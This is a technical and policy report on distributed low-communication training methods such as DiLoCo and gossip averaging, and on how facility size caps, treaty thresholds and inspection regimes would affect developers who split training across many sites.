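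Permanent differences in speed are easier to handle, because a developer can give slow sites less work. When Palanciyan and colleagues gave two supercomputers equal batches, the faster one was idle for 75% of each training phase. Giving it five times as much text per step cut this to 8%. A central coordinator also assigned blocks of text to each site as the site needed them, rather than in advance. Over almost 24 hours, the fastest of the three sites processed 5.5 times as many blocks as the slowest. Sites dropped out four times, and the coordinator reassigned their unfinished blocks, which were 1.2% of the total.

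The model was much worse than one trained at a single site, with a perplexity of 34.7 compared with 28.2, which is about 6% higher loss. The settings may explain part of the gap. Raising the peak learning rate improved the single-site run's perplexity to 24.5, so neither run was close to its best.

Links also fail, and these failures disrupt a method that needs every site more often as M grows. Telecom engineers usually design long-distance links to work 99.999% of the time. Reddy asks whether training could accept 98%. At 98%, if all sites had to be connected at once, 92% of rounds could go ahead with four links, but only 27% with 64.

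If the other sites continue without the missing one, the absence reduces model quality instead of delaying training. In Reddy's simulation of four sites training a tiny network of 22,000 parameters, missing 2% of rounds raised the final loss by 0.8%, which is within the margin of error. Missing 10% raised it by 2.4%, and missing 21% to 25% raised it by 6.7%, or by 15.9% if the outages were long. The loss may rise less with more sites, because each absence removes a quarter of the averaged update with four sites but would remove only a sixty-fourth with 64.

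### Decoupled DiLoCo

In Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, each replica and its chips form a learner, which trains continuously without waiting for the others. A separate program, the syncer, runs on ordinary processors and holds the shared weights and the outer optimizer's state.

The method divides the weights into 24 fragments and synchronizes one fragment at every step, so each fragment's turn comes every 24 steps.

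1. Each learner reports how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received the fragment.
2. The syncer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum K, have reported. It then waits a little longer, within time the exchange does not need, so that more can join.
3. It collects the fragment from those learners and combines their updates, giving each learner the weight tokens × (tokens/steps).
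4. It applies the outer step and sends the new fragment to all the learners, which have continued training in the meantime.

A learner that has taken half the usual number of steps with full-size batches gets half the usual weight. One that has taken all its steps with half-size batches gets only a quarter, because smaller batches give noisier updates. A learner that has been absent for a long time copies the model weights and optimizer state from a healthy learner while the others continue training.

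The extra waiting time in step 2 makes a large difference to model quality. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports a test of eight learners on two types of chip, with the slowest learner 18% behind the fastest and some further variation added. Waiting for all eight gave 84% goodput, the share of available chip time that goes into useful training steps. With a quorum of one and no extra wait, goodput rose to 100%, but the average score on text tasks fell from 54.4 to 51.4. Adding the extra wait kept goodput at 100% and raised the score to 55.3.

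The team also simulated chip failures in very large clusters, assuming that each chip fails once a year on average. With 2.4 million chips, one fails every 13 seconds. The table gives the simulated goodput and the 2-billion-parameter model's text scores under such failures, next to the earlier scores without them. One learner is equivalent to data-parallel training that can continue with fewer chips after a failure.

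| Learners (M) | Goodput, 150,000 chips | Goodput, 600,000 chips | Goodput, 2.4 million chips | Text score, no failures | Text score, failures at 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 69% | 40% | 55.1 | |
| 2 | 94% | 80% | 54% | 55.1 | 54.4 |
| 4 | 96% | 89% | 73% | 55.9 | 54.5 |
| 8 | 98% | 94% | 80% | 54.4 | 54.6 |
| 16 | 99% | 96% | 86% | 54.5 | 53.4 |

A failure interrupts only one learner, so having more learners reduces lost time. The team's rule of thumb is that M learners have the same goodput as one learner with 1/M as many chips. For example, 2.4 million chips split across 16 learners reach 86% goodput, and one learner with 150,000 chips reaches 88%.

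When failures are frequent, the text score stays about the same up to eight learners and drops by about a point at 16. The result at 16 depends on how the syncer combines updates. Updates from different learners point in almost perpendicular directions, so plain averaging shrinks the combined update by a factor of about √M for M learners, or four with 16. To correct this, the syncer averages the lengths and directions separately. With 16 learners and no failures, this raised the text score from 52.7 to 54.5 and the score on image tasks from 28.2 to 33.6. With eight, the text score rose by only 0.3 points and the image score by 3.4.

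Whether the higher goodput makes up for the harm from splitting depends on cluster size. With 2.4 million chips, 16 learners do 2.15 times as much useful work as one. That is more than the 1.1 to 1.9 times as much compute that 16 DiLoCo replicas needed in models of 416 million to 15 billion parameters. With 150,000 chips, 16 learners do only 1.13 times as much useful work as one, which might not be enough.

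These gains do not favour small facilities, because a learner is a group of chips, not a building. An operator with 2.4 million chips in one place could divide them into 16 learners and get the same 86%, with fast links between them. It could also use fewer learners if model quality suffered, whereas a developer with 64 separate sites has less freedom to do so. Separate sites protect against failures that take out a whole facility, such as a power cut, but so do a few large sites.

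In the team's largest geographic test, eight learners spread across the United States trained a 12-billion-parameter model about as fast as eight in one data centre. Data-parallel training over the same links was more than ten times slower, although the team had not reserved extra bandwidth for it.

### Averaging with only some of the sites

Gossip methods replace the average over all replicas with smaller exchanges. In pairwise gossip, the sites form random pairs every round, and each pair averages its results. Each site sends one copy of the model, which saves at most half the traffic of a ring all-reduce. The bigger advantage is that no site depends on all the others. The exchange takes one step instead of 2(M − 1), and a broken link affects only two sites.

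The drawback is that replicas no longer start each round with the same weights. One round of pairwise gossip leaves, on average, this share of the squared disagreement between them:

(M − 2) / (2(M − 1))

The share of disagreement left after each round is 0.43 with eight sites, 0.47 with 16 and 0.49 with 64, so each round removes about half of it even with many sites. A fixed ring, in which each site averages only with its two neighbours, is much slower because information needs many rounds to reach the far side. The time this takes grows roughly with the square of the number of sites.

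Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon (2026), in *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining*, combined gossip with DiLoCo's outer momentum. They trained a 134-million-parameter model with a constant global batch and H = 30, and got these losses:

| Replicas (M) | Full averaging (DiLoCo) | Two random partners | One random partner | Fixed ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.30 | 3.32 | 3.34 | 3.32 |
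| 16 | 3.40 | 3.45 | 3.49 | 3.45 |
| 32 | 3.53 | 3.62 | 3.66 | 3.81 |

Gossip with two random partners raises loss by 0.6% at eight replicas and 2.5% at 32, in addition to the increase from DiLoCo itself. With the fixed ring, the increase at 32 replicas is 7.9%.

Gossip also lets a badly connected site do less work per round without delaying the others. Cagnasso and colleagues simulated eight replicas, one with a tenth of the others' bandwidth. Each replica communicated with one partner per round. The slow replica took 15 inner steps per round while the others took 30, and training reached a given loss well before DiLoCo did.

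*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* averages the weights in the background during the next round and averages the newest updates while the chips wait. Either step can include all replicas or only pairs. The table covers a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same global batch at both replica counts. Distance is the largest average distance between a replica's weights and the mean of all replicas. The last two columns give the share of time the chips are busy in a simulation with 200-megabit-per-second links.

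| Averaging | Distance, M = 8 | Distance, M = 16 | Perplexity, M = 8 | Perplexity, M = 16 | Busy, M = 8 | Busy, M = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 65.5 | 69.0 | 18.65 | 19.99 | 53% | 34% |
| Pairs only | 234.8 | 546.3 | 19.37 | 22.24 | 66% | 49% |
| All replicas, in background | 145.1 | 154.3 | 19.42 | 21.39 | 100% | 52% |
| All in background, then pairs | 106.5 | 109.9 | 18.80 | 20.70 | 66% | 34% |

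When replicas averaged only in pairs, the distance between their weights more than doubled from eight to 16 replicas, and the loss penalty relative to DiLoCo rose from 1.3% to 3.6%. Smaller local batches do not explain most of the increase in distance, which still rose to 483 when each replica kept its original batch size. The methods that average over all replicas in the background kept the distance almost constant but also fell further behind DiLoCo at 16 replicas, so distance does not fully predict the loss penalty.

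The chips were busy less of the time at 16 replicas because each replica was one chip processing half as much text per step, which left it less computation to do per exchange. If the total number of chips were fixed, a step would take about as long as before and this effect would mostly disappear.

In hierarchical averaging, sites first average within groups of close neighbours, then the groups average with each other. This can give exactly the same result as a single ring all-reduce, with no loss of model quality. With 64 sites in eight groups of eight, it takes 28 steps instead of 126, and only 14 of the 28 cross the long links between groups. Each site still sends 1.97 times the model's size in total, but only 0.22 times the model's size leaves its group.

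To reduce traffic further, the groups could average with each other less often than their members do. In 2025, Kim and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, HALoS, to cut traffic between regions. The groups' weights would drift apart between exchanges, much as replicas' weights do in DiLoCo. The loss would probably depend on the number of groups as well as the number of sites, but neither the gossip experiments nor the Decoupled DiLoCo runs tested this.

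## Many small facilities against a few large ones under a size cap

The burden of a facility size cap on a developer depends mainly on how many replicas the cap creates. That number depends on the limit, the size of the project and the legal definition of one facility. Published proposals offer some possible definitions, but they limit things other than facility size.

### What published proposals would limit

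The most detailed recent proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to stop work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip that can do 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the draft keeps the same thresholds.

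An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), proposed banning the development of any AI system that takes more than an agreed amount of computation. This would limit the size of a training run rather than the size of a data centre. In 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would halt construction of AI data centres until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and the local effects of data centres.

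| Proposal | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training run above 10²⁴ operations | Ban |
| Scher and colleagues | Training run above 10²² operations | Approval and monitoring |
| Scher and colleagues | Cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Declaration and inspection |
| Miotti | AI system above an agreed amount of computation | Ban |
| Senate bill | Data centre used for AI at scale, or above 20 megawatts with power-dense or liquid-cooled racks | Halt on building and upgrading |

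None of these is a size cap. The MIRI draft would allow a declared facility of any size and favours large ones. Countries would not be allowed to spread their chips over more places than inspectors can monitor, and the treaty's technical body could require them to consolidate further. The ban on large training runs would also take effect long before the number of sites mattered, since 300,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of their top speed reach 10²⁴ operations in about 2.3 hours.

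The Senate bill's 20-megawatt threshold is enough to power roughly 14,000 H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including servers and cooling. A developer could not avoid the halt by building smaller data centres, because the bill also covers those if they are used for AI at scale. Existing data centres of any size could keep running as they are.

### From a cap to a number of sites

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest data centres had about 300,000 H100-equivalents of computing power. If a developer wanted that much under a cap, the minimum number of sites would be 300,000 divided by the cap in H100-equivalents. If the links between sites were slow and each site held one replica, the extra-compute factors for the 512-million-parameter model would give a rough idea of the efficiency lost.

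The last two columns of the table show 300,000 divided by the factor, which is the size of a single facility that would train an equally good model in the same time. "Best methods" means SOAP or SPlus compared with data-parallel SOAP.

| Cap (H100-equivalents) | Sites | Factor, AdamW | Factor, best methods | Equivalent single facility, AdamW | Equivalent single facility, best methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
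| 100,000 | 3 | 1.1 | below 1.15 | 270,000 | above 260,000 |
| 30,000 | 10 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 180,000 | 250,000 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 90,000 | 190,000 |
| 1,000 | 300 | not measured | not measured | | |

The factors for 10 and 30 sites are interpolated between the replica counts that Belilovsky and colleagues tested. They tested nothing between one replica and eight, so the AdamW factor for three sites comes from Horoi and colleagues' runs with two and four replicas. For the best methods, the factor at eight replicas is an upper limit on the factor at three sites.

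The measurements for this model end at 96 replicas, so the last row has no factors. Extrapolating the best methods' results to 300 sites in the two ways used earlier gives a factor of about 3.5 or 5, equivalent to a single facility of 85,000 or 60,000. For AdamW, the same two extrapolations give factors of about 100 and 500, which are too far apart to be useful.

Under a cap of 100,000, this project would therefore lose little of its computing power, and even under a cap of 30,000 it would lose less than a fifth if it used the best methods. The choice of optimizer matters much more at 30 sites, where AdamW wastes about 70% of the compute and the best methods waste 37%.

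The table also assumes that all the chips update the model's weights together, which is not true of every stage of training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempted answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. According to Epoch AI, many separate machines wrote the answers in the company Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run, using slightly outdated weights and four times as much compute as the machines that did the training.

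If a project of 300,000 H100-equivalents divided its work in the same way, only 60,000 would have to synchronize their updates. These would fit in one site under a cap of 100,000, two under 30,000, six under 10,000 and 60 under 1,000. The chips generating answers could be anywhere, although they would need to receive new weights regularly.

Running a finished model is even easier to spread across sites, since different sites can serve different users without exchanging updates. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* argues that if developers shift towards using more compute when a model answers questions, they will have less need for power-intensive data centres, and rules based on training compute may become less effective. A size cap would become less effective for the same reason.

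### How much each added site contributes

A developer under a cap may also start with one full-size site and ask how much it gains by adding more. If M sites of equal size need F times as much compute as a single large facility to get the same result, together they match a single facility M/F times the size of one site. The table lists M/F for the same 512-million-parameter model, calculated from unrounded factors.

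| Sites (M) | Factor, AdamW | Useful total, AdamW | Factor, best methods | Useful total, best methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 5 | 1.15 | 7 |
| 16 | 2.1 | 8 | 1.4 | 12 |
| 32 | 3.6 | 9 | 1.6 | 20 |
| 64 | 8.4 | 8 | 2.05 | 31 |
| 96 | 16 | 6 | 2.4 | 41 |

With AdamW, the useful total peaks near 32 sites, which together do the work of about nine. Beyond that, adding sites makes the result worse. With the best methods, the total is still rising at 96 sites, which together do the work of about 40.

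The total rises as long as the factor less than doubles when the number of sites doubles. For AdamW, the factor more than doubles between 32 and 64 sites, so the total starts to fall. For the best methods, the factor never comes close to doubling, but each added site contributes less than the one before. Between 8 and 16 sites, each new site adds 0.6 of a site's worth of useful compute, and between 64 and 96 it adds 0.3.

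Nobody knows at how many sites the best methods would peak. If the penalty were the same for each doubling of the number of sites, total work would keep rising as sites were added. If the penalty grew faster, as in the earlier extrapolation, total work would peak at about 400 sites, which would do the work of about 60.

These totals illustrate how the penalty can cancel the benefit of adding sites, but they are not a forecast, because they come from runs with a fixed token budget. A developer with 96 full-size sites would have 96 times as much compute as with one, and would use it to train a larger model with a larger batch. In the experiment, each of the 96 replicas processed only about 11 sequences per step.

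The penalty may be much smaller for larger models. With 16 replicas, the factor for Thérien and colleagues' 15-billion-parameter DiLoCo model was between 1.1 and 1.3, so 16 sites would do the work of 12 to 15, rather than the eight in the table. However, the replicas in the table synchronized every 30 steps, and sites with slow links might have to wait ten times as long.

A developer could also avoid a falling total. With 64 sites and AdamW, it could train on 32 of the sites and use the rest for other work, switch to a better optimizer, or connect neighbouring sites so that they train as one replica.

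### When several sites act as one replica

The number of sites equals the number of replicas only if the links between sites are too slow for data-parallel training. Sites with fast enough links can train as one replica, with no loss of quality.

To estimate how fast the links would have to be, suppose a developer trains a model with one trillion parameters on 300,000 H100-equivalents at 30 sites, using 63 million tokens per step, the batch size Epoch AI gives for DeepSeek-V3. If every token uses all the parameters, a step takes 6 × 10¹² × 63 × 10⁶, or about 3.8 × 10²⁰, operations. At 40% of the chips' top speed, the step takes 3.2 seconds.

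In a ring all-reduce among 30 sites, each site sends 1.93 values per parameter, or 1.93 trillion values per step. At the speed that Reddy simulated for 1,000 km of fibre, one wavelength of light would take 37 seconds to carry them. About a dozen wavelengths would keep up with the training, and a single fibre can carry dozens. If neighbouring sites were 1,000 km apart, sending the 58 messages in sequence would add about 0.3 seconds of delay to each step. The developer would need somewhat more capacity than this, because gradients are not ready until partway through each step.

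A limit only on building size might therefore hardly affect the quality of a company's models if the company can afford fibre between sites. Epoch AI reports that Microsoft, Google and others are already building interconnected data centres of about a gigawatt each. Finding 10 gigawatts of power in one place is difficult, so a company could divide a training run that needs that much among ten such sites.

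A developer that can't connect every site this well could still connect those in the same region. Thirty sites in three regions could form three replicas of ten sites each. Only the exchanges between regions would use DiLoCo, and the AdamW factor would fall from 3.4 to about 1.1. However, all ten sites in a region would have to run at the same time, because a failure at one would interrupt the whole replica.

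The legal definition of a facility then matters more than the size limit. The MIRI draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between machines exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to perform workloads together. Scher and colleagues wrote this definition to decide which chips owners must declare. If a size cap used the same definition, all the sites in a DiLoCo run would count as one cluster, even with slow links, because they are networked to perform a workload together.

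The Senate bill treats "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" as one data centre if they have the same owner or operator. It doesn't specify whether a fibre link makes two distant sites "connected". If a fibre link does count, a cap based on this definition would limit a company's whole network.

The table compares four possible rules for the same 300,000 chips, each with a limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents.

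| What the rule limits | What the developer could do | Replicas | Factor, AdamW | Factor, best methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of each building | Join all 30 sites with fast fibre | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Size of each building, and fast links between regions | Join ten sites in each of three regions | 3 | 1.1 | below 1.15 |
| Size of each building, and all fast links between buildings | Train one replica at each site | 30 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
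| Total size of all connected sites | Train on 10,000 chips | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last rule causes no loss from splitting, but it leaves the developer with a thirtieth of the chips. It limits the computing power in a training run, much as Miotti and MIRI would, so it restricts the developer far more than the other three rules do.

The speed allowed by a link limit matters too. If each site could send only 25 gigabits per second, exchanging updates for the trillion-parameter model would take about 21 minutes, or 390 training steps. Sites that kept training during the exchange would therefore need to synchronize at least 390 steps apart. Sending four bits per value instead of 16 would reduce this minimum to about 100 steps. The factors in the table come from runs that synchronized every 30 steps, so a 25-gigabit limit could raise them considerably.

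Limiting the links inside a facility would have a different effect from capping its size. The MIRI draft would let its technical body restrict the bandwidth between chips so that the chips could run existing models but not train new ones. Scher and colleagues note that, with 2025 algorithms, training needs much more bandwidth than running a model. Low-communication training narrows this gap for links between sites, but a large replica still needs fast links among its own chips.

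### Sites too small to hold the model

DiLoCo needs every site, or group of well-connected sites, to hold a full copy of the model and its training data structures. With AdamW, a common arrangement takes 16 bytes per parameter:

- 2 bytes for the weight used in calculations
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for AdamW's two running averages

At 16 bytes per parameter, a trillion parameters take 16 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 200 AI chips that hold 80 gigabytes each. The chips also need room for intermediate results. DiLoCo's shared weights and outer momentum add another 8 bytes per parameter if stored at full precision, but a site can keep them in ordinary computer memory because it uses them only once per round.

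This minimum does not matter for a trillion-parameter model under any of the four caps. Even a site with 1,000 such chips has 80 terabytes of memory, enough for 5 trillion parameters at 16 bytes each. But a site with 16 chips has only 1.28 terabytes, enough for about 80 billion. If a cap were that low, a developer would have to train a smaller model or divide the model itself among sites.

In pipeline parallelism, each site holds some of the model's layers. The first site processes a piece of text, and each site passes its results to the next. After the last site calculates the loss, gradients travel back along the same chain. A trillion-parameter model would need a chain of 13 sites with 16 chips each.

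Without compression, the chain computes the same gradients as a single site would, so the division does not make the model worse. The cost is waiting time. The last site has nothing to do until the first text arrives, and the first has nothing to do near the end of each batch. If p sites process a batch in n equal portions, each site is idle for this share of the time, even with instant links:

(p − 1) / (n + p − 1)

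For 13 sites and 100 portions, this is 11%. Slow links add further delays because the sites exchange data for every portion of every batch, instead of once every tens or hundreds of steps.

Those delays affect larger models less. Epoch AI describes a "square-cube law" from a 2023 paper by Ryabinin and colleagues. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data sent from one site to the next for each token but quadruples the computation at each site, so communication takes a smaller share of the time.

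The company Pluralis Research has reduced the traffic up to 100-fold by compressing the results that pass between layers. It used this method to train an 8-billion-parameter model, and it also trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on volunteers' machines. These runs show that the method works at a modest scale. Epoch AI expects bandwidth-saving methods to reduce model quality somewhat, and many of them have not been tested at scale or together. The extra-compute factors for DiLoCo do not apply to such a chain, because the chain can use data-parallel updates.

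Splitting the model across sites would also leave a large project with far too many replicas for any measured result to apply. With 16 chips per site, 300,000 H100s would fill 18,750 sites, or about 1,440 chains of 13 sites. Each chain could hold one replica, and the developer would still have to combine the replicas' updates.

### Paying for the loss

Better optimizers make a fixed size cap less effective. At 30 sites, replacing AdamW with the best methods raises the equivalent single facility from 90,000 to 190,000 H100-equivalents. If a regulator had chosen the cap based on AdamW's penalty, developers could recover about half of the lost capacity by switching. The remaining penalty is not permanent either, since most of these improvements date from 2025 and 2026.

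A developer can also train for longer, as Epoch AI suggested. With a factor of 1.6, a run that takes 100 days at one large facility would take 160 days at 30 sites, or 340 days with AdamW's factor of 3.4.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for the largest training runs grows about fivefold per year. At that rate, a factor of 1.6 corresponds to between three and four months of growth, and a factor of 3.4 to about nine months. A cap that left developers with 30 replicas might therefore delay a given level of training by months, but would not prevent it. The delay could matter commercially, because a competitor not subject to the cap could train an equally good model sooner.

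Buying more chips is a less efficient way to make up the loss, because under a cap the extra chips must go in additional sites, which raises the factor. To match 30 sites' worth of chips in one facility, a developer using the best methods would need about 60 sites, not the 48 that a constant factor of 1.6 implies. With AdamW, no number of sites tested would be enough, since the useful total never exceeds nine sites' worth. Larger models might avoid this problem, but no experiment has tested that with so many replicas.

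The extra-compute factor leaves out the cost of the buildings and links, and any time lost to slow or broken sites. Thirty sites need 30 power connections, sets of cooling equipment and maintenance teams.

Smaller sites may also have an advantage if they can connect to the grid sooner. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* (2026) finds that how quickly a data centre gets power matters more to its returns than energy costs or tax incentives. If a developer could connect 30 small sites a year sooner than one very large site, the earlier start could outweigh a 60% longer training run. But if each site had to wait for its own permit and grid connection, the delays could make the cap more expensive.

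### What inspectors could see

Large facilities make rules on AI computing easier to enforce. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn that low-communication methods could make training harder to detect and shut down, and could spread AI capabilities to more people. They distinguish distributed training, which uses several clusters, from decentralised training, which relies on contributions from a community.

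A size cap would lead a declared company to distribute its training across sites. The company would remain responsible for all of them, and a government could order it to stop. In peer-to-peer training, no single operator controls the network, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the "no off-switch problem". Not every multi-site run has this problem.

More sites mean more work for inspectors, even when the owner cooperates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres with 5,000 each. If those sites can train one model together, inspectors who watch only the largest data centres will miss relevant activity. The paper warns that even small advances in distributed training could require very invasive monitoring.

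Scher and colleagues estimate that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that sites with 10,000 are probably relatively easy too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A cap of 10,000 chips would therefore leave a developer's sites large enough to notice. A cap of 1,000 would probably impose a larger training penalty but also make it harder for governments to confirm that companies had declared everything.

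The number of inspections would grow as well. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide in December 2025. Housing all of them would take at least 157 sites under a cap of 100,000, 1,570 under a cap of 10,000 and 15,700 under a cap of 1,000. For comparison, Scher and colleagues say the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities.

Some writers doubt that governments can control computing power in the long run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats the researcher Mueller's view as the strongest sceptical position. Mueller says AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computing infrastructure in general. The paper warns that large training runs could become much harder to detect within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling.

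The concern dates to at least 2024, when Prime Intellect trained the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 across several continents. Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2024) pointed out that much of AI policy assumes the most advanced models will come from centralized computing. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that regulators need to account for distributed training when they design rules.

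Large facilities will probably remain important for some time. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest models overall. Compute for the largest internet-trained models was growing about 20-fold per year, compared with fivefold for the largest runs overall, but Epoch AI did not expect them to catch up this decade. It saw obtaining enough chips as a bigger obstacle than the training methods.

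Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model across several data centres. A large company can therefore use distributed training without giving up large facilities. Kryś and colleagues add that some policies, such as export controls, remain relevant. Those controls limit who can obtain chips, regardless of how many buildings the chips are in.

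Others see the spread of training as a benefit. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues that networks of smaller organisations could train capable models if training did not require tightly connected infrastructure, which would weaken a few companies' control over AI. Kryś and colleagues also list less concentrated power as a possible benefit, along with privacy-preserving training on data that owners would not otherwise share.

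A size cap alone would do little to produce those benefits. One company could own all 30 sites and control the model as fully as if it had a single large facility. A rule meant to spread control as well as chips would have to address who owns the sites and the finished model.
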